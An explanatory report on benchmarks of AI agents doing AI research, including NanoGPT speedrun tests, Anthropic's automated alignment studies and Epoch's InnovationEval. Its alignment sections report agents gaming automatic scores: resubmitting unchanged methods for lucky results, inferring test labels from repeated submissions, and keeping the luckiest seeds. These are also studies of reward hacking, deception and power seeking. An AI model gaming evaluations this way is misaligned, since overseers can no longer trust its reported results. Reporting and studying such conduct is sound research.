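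In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed while another agent rewrote the scaffold's code. The rewritten versions achieved a higher average percentile on 22 MLE-bench competitions that were not used to choose the rewrites. Scaffolds have clearly contributed to the rise, but so have models.

### Could the agents have remembered the answers?

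Kaggle's competitions are public, and winners often explain their solutions online. A model may have been trained on those explanations and could win a medal by reproducing them. Chan and colleagues tested for this in several ways.

The MLE-bench paper compared the code behind every medal-winning submission from GPT-4o and o1-preview, both running in AIDE, with up to 50 public solutions to the same competition. No submission was more than 60% similar to any of these solutions, the paper's threshold for suspected plagiarism. The paper also measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition, using the average probability the model assigned to each successive piece of text in the competition's page and its five most popular discussion posts. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have seen before. GPT-4o did no better on the more familiar competitions.

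MLE-bench also tested GPT-4o with all 75 competition descriptions rewritten to remove references to Kaggle and the competitions' names. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

These checks are good evidence that memorization did not inflate GPT-4o's score, but much weaker evidence about agents that score 70%. GPT-4o won few medals, so memorization could not have accounted for many, and a newer model may have memorized more or may use what it memorized better. The similarity check can detect copied code but not a borrowed strategy. Chan and colleagues make no guarantee about later models.

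Some later agents also learn from Kaggle or the web in ways that these checks do not cover. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) reports that ML-Master 2.0 first practised on 407 other Kaggle competitions. This is a fair way to prepare, since people also improve by practising, but it makes the score a poorer guide to how the agent would do on research unlike a Kaggle competition. Pro² Agent searches the web for methods during its run. MLE-bench forbids agents from looking at other people's solutions, but a search for the best way to classify a particular kind of medical image could still turn up the winners' ideas. Running the agents without web access on competitions that finished after their models' training would test how much this matters.

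## Speeding up model training

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made a piece of Anthropic's training code run about 52 times as fast. In July, METR (2026) reported giving six agents up to $10,000 each to speed up a different piece of training code, and the best one made it about 1.5% faster. In both tests, the goal was to train a small language model just as well in less time.

Most of the difference in size comes from headroom, the improvement still available at the agent's starting point. Anthropic's code had a lot left to fix, whereas METR started its agents from the 78th record in a public contest. Headroom does not explain why Claude easily beat the human reference on Anthropic's task while agents ended up behind it on METR's.

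### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test that the company runs on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes what appears to be the same task and says the training runs only on CPUs.

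| Who did the work | Date | Speed-up over the starting code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | About 3× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 52× |
| A skilled human, in four to eight hours | – | About 4× |

The human figure comes from an expert's reference solution, which Anthropic treats as four to eight hours of work. It doesn't measure how far the same expert would get in a week. On a kernel-writing task in the same system card, Anthropic estimates that a person would reach a 4× speedup in about one hour and 200× in about eight. A speedup figure therefore means little without knowing the task, and people can sometimes go far beyond their early gains.

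Claude cut the running time by 98%, compared with 75% for the human improvement. That is 131% of the human improvement when measured in time saved, and 285% on a logarithmic scale.

Anthropic advises against relying too much on the 52× figure, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It also says the figure should not be read as a speed-up of real-world training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. Going from 3× to 52× in under a year is a very large improvement on this task.

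### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, entrants try to train a language model as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, the same size as the smallest GPT-2. The rules require entrants to use one machine with eight H100s and to reach a loss of 3.28 on text held back from training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Entrants may change nearly everything else, including the model's architecture, the optimizer and the low-level code.

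Whoever beats the current time publishes the code, and the next entrant builds on it. By April 2026, 82 records had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Of the 38 contributors, ten account for 90% of the total speed-up.

In an April note, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques imported from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by a further factor of 3.0, and inventions by a further factor of 1.6. One entrant gained 30% mostly by switching to a newly released library. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, the Muon optimizer, which developers have since used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2. About a third of the later records were inventions, as entrants had used up many of the ideas they could borrow.

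Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents, Station, found that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, though it judged them similar to recent human ones. Nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts the agents made or how closely people directed them.

### Copying known records in 2025

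A year earlier, agents had trouble even repeating what people had already done. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) has 19 tasks based on the contest's first 21 records. In each task, an agent started from one record's code and tried to match the speed of the next record. The score was the share of the training-time gap between the two records that the agent closed.

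Some agents also received hints: pseudocode (an outline of the code change), a description in words, a short paper about the improvement, or a combination of these. With all three hints, the best agent, running OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered 46% of the human speed-up on average. With pseudocode alone, it recovered about 40%. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20%. Later records tended to be harder to reproduce.

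Much of the difficulty was turning a description into working code. The agents had trouble with the record that switched libraries, possibly because the library was too new to be in their models' training data. When Zhao and colleagues gave them documentation with usage examples, o3-mini's share fell from 10% to 6%.

Errors also accumulated when o3-mini had to build on its own code instead of the next human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. These agents were far from being able to improve on the 78th record.

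### How the expenditure horizon works

METR's 2026 test asks how much money someone would have to spend before people became the better buy. It calls this amount the expenditure horizon. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. **Estimate what human progress costs.** METR estimates that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.
2. **Run the agent and track its spending.** Each agent started from the 78th record, which trains the model in 85.56 seconds. It could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including both the cost of the model and the rent of the GPUs.
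3. **Test the agent's claims again.** METR reran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times, along with the best intermediate solutions for every $500 spent.
4. **Find where the lines cross.** The horizon is the budget at which the agent's improvement equals what people would achieve for the same money.

An invented agent shows how the crossing works. The human line rises by 1% for every $2,500:

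| Spent | Agent's speed-up | Human speed-up for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| $2,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 1.4% | 4.0% |

This agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. With less than that to spend, the agent gives the larger improvement, and with more, people do.

However, a sensible buyer would switch from the agent to people well before spending $3,000. Raising spending on the agent from $1,000 to $2,000 adds only 0.2% to the speed-up, whereas people would add 0.4% for the same money. Stopping the agent at around $1,000 yields a 0.9% speed-up that would have cost $2,250 in human labour, a saving of about $1,250. METR considers this saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value than the horizon, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

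The method works only if the agent's returns diminish faster than people's. If an agent outperformed people at every budget, the lines would never cross and the agent would have no expenditure horizon.

### What the six agents achieved

METR estimated horizons of $0 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and $600 to $3,300 for the other four agents. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest at $3,300.

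Opus 4.8's final speed-up was about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds of an 85-second run, and GPT-5.5's was about 1%. METR estimates that people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but their gains disappeared when METR tested the final code again. Training times vary from run to run, so the fastest of many versions is often fastest by chance. If 100 versions are equally fast and chance moves each measured time by about 0.3%, the version with the best time will typically look about 0.75% faster than it is, which is half of Opus 4.8's gain. METR told agents to confirm promising solutions with eight runs, but the recorded scores still overstated progress.

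The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the main ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and estimated that about 70% were fit to merge into the project. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the GPUs, which gained about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 found it by studying how long each training step took. Opus 4.8's best idea was to shorten the training schedule by about 60 steps and give the last stage a larger share of it, which gained 0.6% to 0.8%.

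Most of the rejected ideas were brittle, fitted so closely to one target loss that they may not help anywhere else. Opus 4.8 extended training past the end of its schedule until the model just reached the target, and GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought even many of the acceptable ones would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely combinations of a few settings.

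METR's horizons count all the speed-up that survived re-testing, including the parts the maintainer would reject. The maintainer would merge about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves speed-ups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%, worth about $2,250 and $1,250 of human work.

Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR gave each agent continuous access to 32 H100 GPUs. Human contributors mostly worked on a single GPU, and the two whom METR interviewed had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records combined. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not computing. METR expects that better software would make the agents cheaper but doubts that it would raise the maximum speed-up much.

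### How uncertain the human cost is

METR describes the $2,500 figure as highly uncertain. It is based partly on the memories of two prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their records took 142 hours in total. Those records added up to a 9.8% speed-up, so each 1% took about 14 hours of work.

For the rest of the contest, METR used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours behind each record from the code changes and discussions. These estimates averaged about 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates were too low on the six records that also had human estimates, so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gives the 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that multiplier is 1.07 to 2.62. This uncertainty alone would put the figure anywhere from about 11 to 27 hours per 1%, or roughly $1,600 to $4,000.

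The model's estimates for individual records were much less reliable. For one record, the model estimated about seven hours of work, but a contributor reported spending 40, much of it on reading and experiments that did not appear in the code.

METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human effort. Its figure omits the research behind papers that contributors borrowed from, and most of the time people spent thinking and talking about ideas. One of the two contributors estimated that background work at about 500 hours over a year. Spread over his 18 records, it adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average.

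METR therefore recalculated the horizons with a lower and a much higher cost:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that the speed-up at which the lines cross should depend less on the human cost than the dollar figure does. That holds for the two higher costs, where Opus 4.8 crosses at 1.3% and 1.4%. At $1,000 per 1% speed-up, however, it crosses at 0.12%, and GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead of it. At that human cost, these agents are worth very little on their own, but if a 1% speed-up costs $10,000, a single run of Opus 4.8 replaces more than $14,000 of human work.

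### Headroom, and what it leaves unexplained

The speedrun's history shows how much people's results depend on the remaining room for improvement. Up to about the 19th record, METR estimates that a 1% speed-up cost only about $200 in labour, not counting the research that entrants borrowed. At that rate, $10,000 would buy 50 successive 1% improvements and cut the training time by 39%. At the later rate of $2,500 per improvement, the same money would buy four and cut the time by about 4%. The smaller gain doesn't imply that the contestants had become worse at research.

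An agent that started from the original 45-minute code could likewise report a very large speedup, since the 78th record is already more than 30 times as fast. METR tried starting agents from the 12th record, which takes about five minutes, but they had already learned some of the later improvements. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from the 14th record. METR excluded these runs from its results. When METR asked the models about records after the 78th, none showed any knowledge of them.

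Another example is the contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on *CIFAR-10*, a standard set of small labelled pictures, as fast as possible. The record is 1.98 seconds on one A100. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a 2026 post, reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on that record. The experimenters therefore started them from an older 2.59-second solution, so that there would be some improvement to measure.

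Limited headroom reduces what both people and agents can gain, so it can't by itself explain why agents are ahead in one comparison and behind in the other. The length of the comparisons explains part of the difference. Anthropic's human reference represents four to eight hours of work, which would cost $600 to $1,200 at METR's wage. At the same wage, Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 equals 22 hours of human work. The best agents were therefore ahead of about a day's human work on both tasks, but METR's comparison continued past that point. In RE-Bench, people similarly overtook agents as the hours increased.

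METR explains the crossover by comparing research to picking apples. Agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the high ones, which people get to slowly. A second agent doesn't double the harvest, because it reaches for the same apples. On Anthropic's task, an agent can do very well by applying known techniques that the starting code lacks. By the 78th speedrun record, people had already applied most of those techniques, and agents had contributed a few improvements too. Further improvements more often required a new idea.

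Noise also matters far more on the speedrun. Timing error could not plausibly produce a 52× speed-up, but a 1% speed-up is close to the smallest the contest can measure. Before changing anything, one entrant reran an 86.10-second record and got 86.74 seconds, a difference of 0.7%.

Anthropic and METR also chose their tasks for different reasons. Anthropic built its test to watch for dangerous abilities in its own models. Outsiders cannot inspect the starting code. METR chose a public contest with a clear score, steady progress and results that take few resources to check. It acknowledges that such tidy tasks could make agents look more useful than they are in real research, a caution that applies at least as much to Anthropic's task. Neither test measures people and agents working together, as many researchers now do.

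### Newer models on the optimizer track

METR's test did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder noted. Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company, has since tested all three on a different track of the speedrun. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) covers 153 runs with 18 models.

On this track, entrants try to reduce the number of training steps rather than the training time, mainly by improving the optimizer and the training schedule. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps, a claim the organisers had not yet accepted. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. To claim an improvement, it had to train the model eight times, with random seeds it could not change, and reach an average loss slightly below the target.

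| Model | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap closed after 24 hours | Share closed by its best result | Days run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

Opus 4.8 cut the number of training steps by 8% here but cut training time by only 1.5% in METR's test. The two tests use different units and hardware, but they also differ in how much room there was for improvement. People had already shown that a 21% reduction from the baseline used here was possible.

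After the first day, Fable 5 doubled the share of the gap it had closed, so its progress did not stall as quickly as that of METR's agents. It also ran for much longer than the other models in the table. After 24 hours it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, less than the 54 or so steps by which two runs of the same model typically differ at that point. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one, which favours every agent in the table. Grok 4.6, released in August, closed 10% of the gap, but its run lasted little more than half a day, which is too short to say much about the model.

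The models mostly found the same ideas, and Prime Intellect saw no fundamentally new method in any run. The stronger models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests before giving up on an idea, removed changes that had stopped helping, and went back to old failures after the rest of the code had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that each made results worse alone, and one late re-test gained 31 steps. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs in its own implementation.

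The human baseline improved substantially between May and August. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), published in May, Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps against a human baseline of 2,990. The two agents in that experiment used about 14,000 H200 hours over roughly 10,000 training runs. Measured against that human baseline, Opus 5's August result would have closed 123% of the gap instead of 54%, although the checking rules may have differed slightly.

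On the original track, where entrants compete on time, agents seem to have recovered much less. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the AI company Intology in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access. They recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months.

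## Fixing alignment failures: agents and 28 human researchers

On the NanoGPT speedrun, agents had to improve on two years of work by human contestants, and fell behind. Agents did much better in two Anthropic studies of alignment research, which tries to make AI models behave as intended. In the larger study, the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers worked on. However, only the agents could test and revise their ideas.

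*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that retrained small models to remove one kind of bad behaviour at a time. The team later narrowed the title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and changed the claim that the methods preserve a model's general abilities to say that they "largely" preserve them.

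### Ten failures and the rules for fixing them

An alignment failure here is a specific unwanted behaviour that existing tests can measure, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each of ten failures, Chen and colleagues chose an openly released model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that still had plenty of room to improve. Other agents surveyed the research literature, and then five agents worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeated the same cycle:

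1. The agent reads the survey and the results so far, including the other agents' code, and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects it if it breaks the rules.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents.

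The agents could change the training method, the data and the way the model produces its answers. They could not use test data or train the model on text from Claude or any larger model. The ban on such text avoids an objection to PostTrainBench, where a better teacher model could account for part of an agent's success.

Most methods used the small model's own answers for training. On sycophancy, the winning method adjusted the model's internal activations to steer it away from flattering answers, then trained it to behave that way without the steering. When the team allowed only supervised fine-tuning, the best result on sycophancy fell from 26% of the gap to 6%.

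### The score and the check on other abilities

Each failure had three to five tests. The agents' score on each test was the share of the gap they closed, measured against a perfect score instead of a human result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap scores 43%, compared with 50% for an ordinary average. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall, so agents had to improve on every test.

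Because a model that refuses every request would look safe but be useless, the team also tested general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and instruction-following. They disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these fell entirely below the untrained model's.

This check could miss a substantial loss, because each test had only 200 or 300 questions and a method failed only if its score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times if rises and falls were equally likely and the results were independent. Anthropic's claim that the fixes work without degrading capabilities is probably too strong.

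### What the 28 researchers did

The agents made progress on all ten failures, though how much varied widely. The human column shows the best idea's score on the safety tests alone, ignoring the check on other abilities:

| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Agents' best method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 68% |
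| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 23% |
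| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's stated belief | 26% | 12% |

The researchers only proposed methods. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to fill in a form describing the training objective, the data sources and how to generate the data. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own. They submitted 30 ideas.

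The researchers' task included no experiments, so they had no equivalent of the agents' GPU time. The team implemented each proposal, trained the model three times with different random seeds, and scored the results. The researchers could not use the scores to revise their ideas.

This mattered even for the best human proposal for fixing deception, which described its training settings as "starting values to tune". The agents' winning method used the same central idea, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it, but the agents had tried 163 methods by the end of that run.

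As on the speedrun, taking the best of so many noisy scores overstates the agents' result. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison between agents and people. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced better ideas with more time, resources and incentive.

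In Anthropic's most striking comparison, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best results from several runs, whereas the human figure averages six proposals. Two of those proposals closed 51% and 68%, so the other four must have closed almost nothing. The agents' lead is much smaller when the best method on each side is compared, at 82% against 68%.

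On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero and passed the check on other abilities, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best such idea. Five agents worked in parallel, so this took 43 hours of agent work, which cost roughly $170 plus GPU costs at the paper's rate of about $4 an hour. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost up to $1,200.

Another experiment helps show whether the agents led because they had better ideas or because they had the chance to improve them. The team started 30 new agent runs from the human ideas and 30 from ideas the agents chose, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the human ideas were not much worse starting points, though the agents could abandon an idea after a fair try. Much of the agents' lead therefore probably came from testing and revising.

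### Weak-to-strong supervision

People could run experiments in the April 2026 study, which *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes in full. The problem was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, a small-scale version of a problem people may face in supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The models' main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better.

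The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the gap closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model is right 80% when trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 70% when trained on the weak model's labels, the PGR is 0.5.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Two of the study's authors | Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 |
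| Time | 7 days | 5 days, 800 agent-hours in total |
| Cost | – | About $18,000 |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also had a narrower job, which was to tune four methods from earlier papers. The agents started with the code for those methods and could also invent new ones. The human score therefore measures what known methods achieve with a week of tuning, and two researchers trying to invent a new method might have done better.

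People also contributed to the agents' result by suggesting a different, deliberately vague direction to each one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these suggestions the agents settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR below 0.7, almost three times the human PGR. The August agents gained nothing from human ideas, but those ideas were detailed proposals, and the agents had already read a literature survey.

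### Why a quick automatic score helps agents

In both studies, a computer could score an idea soon after training finished, so agents could try many ideas without anyone having to judge them, and a bad guess did little harm. Anthropic suggests that running many experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work. It deliberately chose a problem with one objective measure of success and calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

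Much alignment research has no automatic score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that agents' work on harder-to-check problems could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Experts have to judge such work, which is slower and more expensive than scoring it automatically.

Fast scoring also gives agents many chances to raise the score without solving the problem. The April agents could submit answers as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively let the agents use the test set to choose between methods. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

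In August, the team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

### Results on new tests

An experiment in the August study shows that a method can fail badly outside the test agents optimise it for. Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection test. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but on two related tests the agents had not used, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Three teams working on jailbreaks also made progress on their own test, but their average change on unseen tests was close to zero. The same problem could go unnoticed in PostTrainBench, where agents work towards one visible test.

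Optimising several tests at once worked better. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. Some of these hidden tests were closely similar to the visible ones. The hidden test for power seeking, for example, used different games from the same benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

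Petri provides a more independent check in the main experiments, because the team did not use it to choose the methods. It is an auditing tool in which one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the worst response from 1 to 10. Lower ratings are safer. For two failures, the team audited methods from different points in the agents' rankings:

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
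|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning methods were clearly safer than the untrained models, but barely different from methods in the middle of the ranking. Raising the score further may have done little for behaviour in new situations, or models this small may already have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. The team audited only four methods per failure, so it could not tell which explanation was right. Either way, the agents' 14-point lead over the best human idea on deception might make little difference outside the tests.

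Results from the April study carried over less consistently. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it about doubled the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

Anthropic then tried one agent-found method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78 and that the method that scored 0.97 was not tried in production. They tried only one simple way of extracting Sonnet's preferences, and they suspect it gave too weak a signal.

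The August team also had agents optimise Petri's ratings directly on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, with eight H100s per agent. The average rating across ten kinds of harm fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring attempt had more than twice the winner's overall score, but the team rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests.

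In the most ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. On this measure, the agent achieved about 90% of the improvement from Anthropic's full training, with only about 2,400 examples. But the agent had used Petri's ratings to choose its data, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The audit also covered only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix.

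## InnovationEval: rediscovering a published post-training method

Anthropic's alignment agents probably beat the human researchers' ideas because they could test and revise their own. Agents could also run experiments in InnovationEval, a test published in October 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. But they had a harder goal, which was to invent a post-training method as good as one from a recent research paper. After Epoch corrected the scores, the better of its two agents had achieved 15% of the published method's gain, and the other had achieved none of it.

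### The task

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and continue until they succeeded or gave up. They had no internet access.

That budget is generous compared with those in most of the tests so far. It is 300 times the PostTrainBench budget for one run and would cost $7,500 to $9,000 at that benchmark's H100 rental price.

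The human reference was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a January 2026 paper that neither model had seen. Any method that was new to the agents and produced a similar gain would have counted, even if it was not SDPO.

The starting score came from an existing post-training method, which Owen and Bye call a strong baseline without naming it. An agent's share of the gap is its gain over that baseline divided by SDPO's gain over the same baseline. In PostTrainBench, agents earned much of their credit by teaching a base model to answer in the right format. Teaching the format would earn no credit here if the baseline method already does so.

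### How SDPO works

SDPO was designed to improve on reinforcement learning in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method of this kind, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

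This has two weaknesses. Every token in a wrong answer gets the same −0.58, even if the only mistake is a small one on the last line. And if all eight answers are wrong, they all score zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the paper that introduced SDPO, gets more information out of each attempt. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
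2. It receives feedback, such as an error message from code that failed or a correct answer to the same question.
3. The same model reads its original answer again with the feedback in its prompt. At each token, it calculates how likely it would now be to write each possible next token.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the feedback, towards these better-informed ones.

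The model thus serves as its own teacher. The teacher's only advantage over the student is that it has seen the feedback, whereas in ordinary distillation the teacher is a stronger model.

Suppose the question asks for a program that finds the largest number in a list. The model writes "best = 0" and then replaces this value whenever it meets a larger number. The program fails on a list of negative numbers, and the feedback reports that for −3 and −1 it returned 0 instead of −1. These invented probabilities show what the model might write after "best =":

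| What comes next | Without feedback | With feedback | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | −2.5 |
| The first number in the list | 30% | 90% | +1.1 |
| Anything else | 10% | 5% | −0.7 |

The last column is the training signal, which pushes the model strongly away from 0 and towards the correct start. Elsewhere in the program, the feedback changes nothing, so the two sets of probabilities are almost equal and the signal is close to zero. The model can therefore learn from one failed attempt, and the correction applies mainly to the line that caused the failure.

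*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), a later paper that builds on SDPO, writes the quantity that training reduces as:

loss = Σ*ₜ* KL( π(· | *x*, *y*₍<*t*₎) ‖ π(· | *x*, *f*, *y*₍<*t*₎) )

Here *x* is the question, *y*₍<*t*₎ is the answer up to position *t*, *f* is the feedback, and π gives the model's probabilities for the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is about 1.23 for the two columns in the table and would be zero if they were identical. Each update holds the probabilities with feedback fixed and moves the probabilities without feedback towards them.

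The extra step takes fairly little compute because the teacher only scores an existing answer rather than writing a new one, and a model can score all the tokens of a finished text at once. However, *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) points out that the method depends on how good the teacher is. A model that can't interpret the error message will give itself poor guidance. The paper therefore uses GRPO for correct answers, and SDPO for wrong ones when the teacher has useful information to work from.

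None of SDPO's ingredients was wholly new. Researchers already knew that models could use feedback in their prompts, and had trained models by distillation on the models' own answers. An agent without access to the 2026 paper could in principle have combined these ideas.

### From 35% to 15%

Of the two agents, only Sol improved on the baseline. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Epoch made two corrections to this figure.

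The first correction compares scores after similar amounts of elapsed time, because Sol's method made training significantly slower. The second removes the part of the gain that came from repeating nearly identical runs, which Epoch ruled out of scope. With both corrections, Sol's share falls to 15%.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the baseline scores 50, SDPO scores 60 after ten hours of training, and Sol's slower method scores 53.5 after fourteen hours:

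| How Sol's method is scored | Score | Share of SDPO's gain |
|---|---|---|
| After its own fourteen hours | 53.5 | 35% |
| After ten hours, like SDPO | 52.5 | 25% |
| After ten hours, without one point from repeated runs | 51.5 | 15% |

Only the 35% and the 15% match Epoch's results. The real corrections may have contributed in different proportions.

A comparison at equal training time is the better guide to whether someone should switch to Sol's method today, because training time costs money and the baseline might also improve with the same extra hours. There is still a case for the higher figure, because research code is often slow when first written, and an engineer might later speed it up without changing the method. A slow method could also be worth using if it eventually reached a score that faster ones could not.

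Even the 15% overstates how much Sol invented. The task was to find something new, but Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. The improvement in training was real but small.

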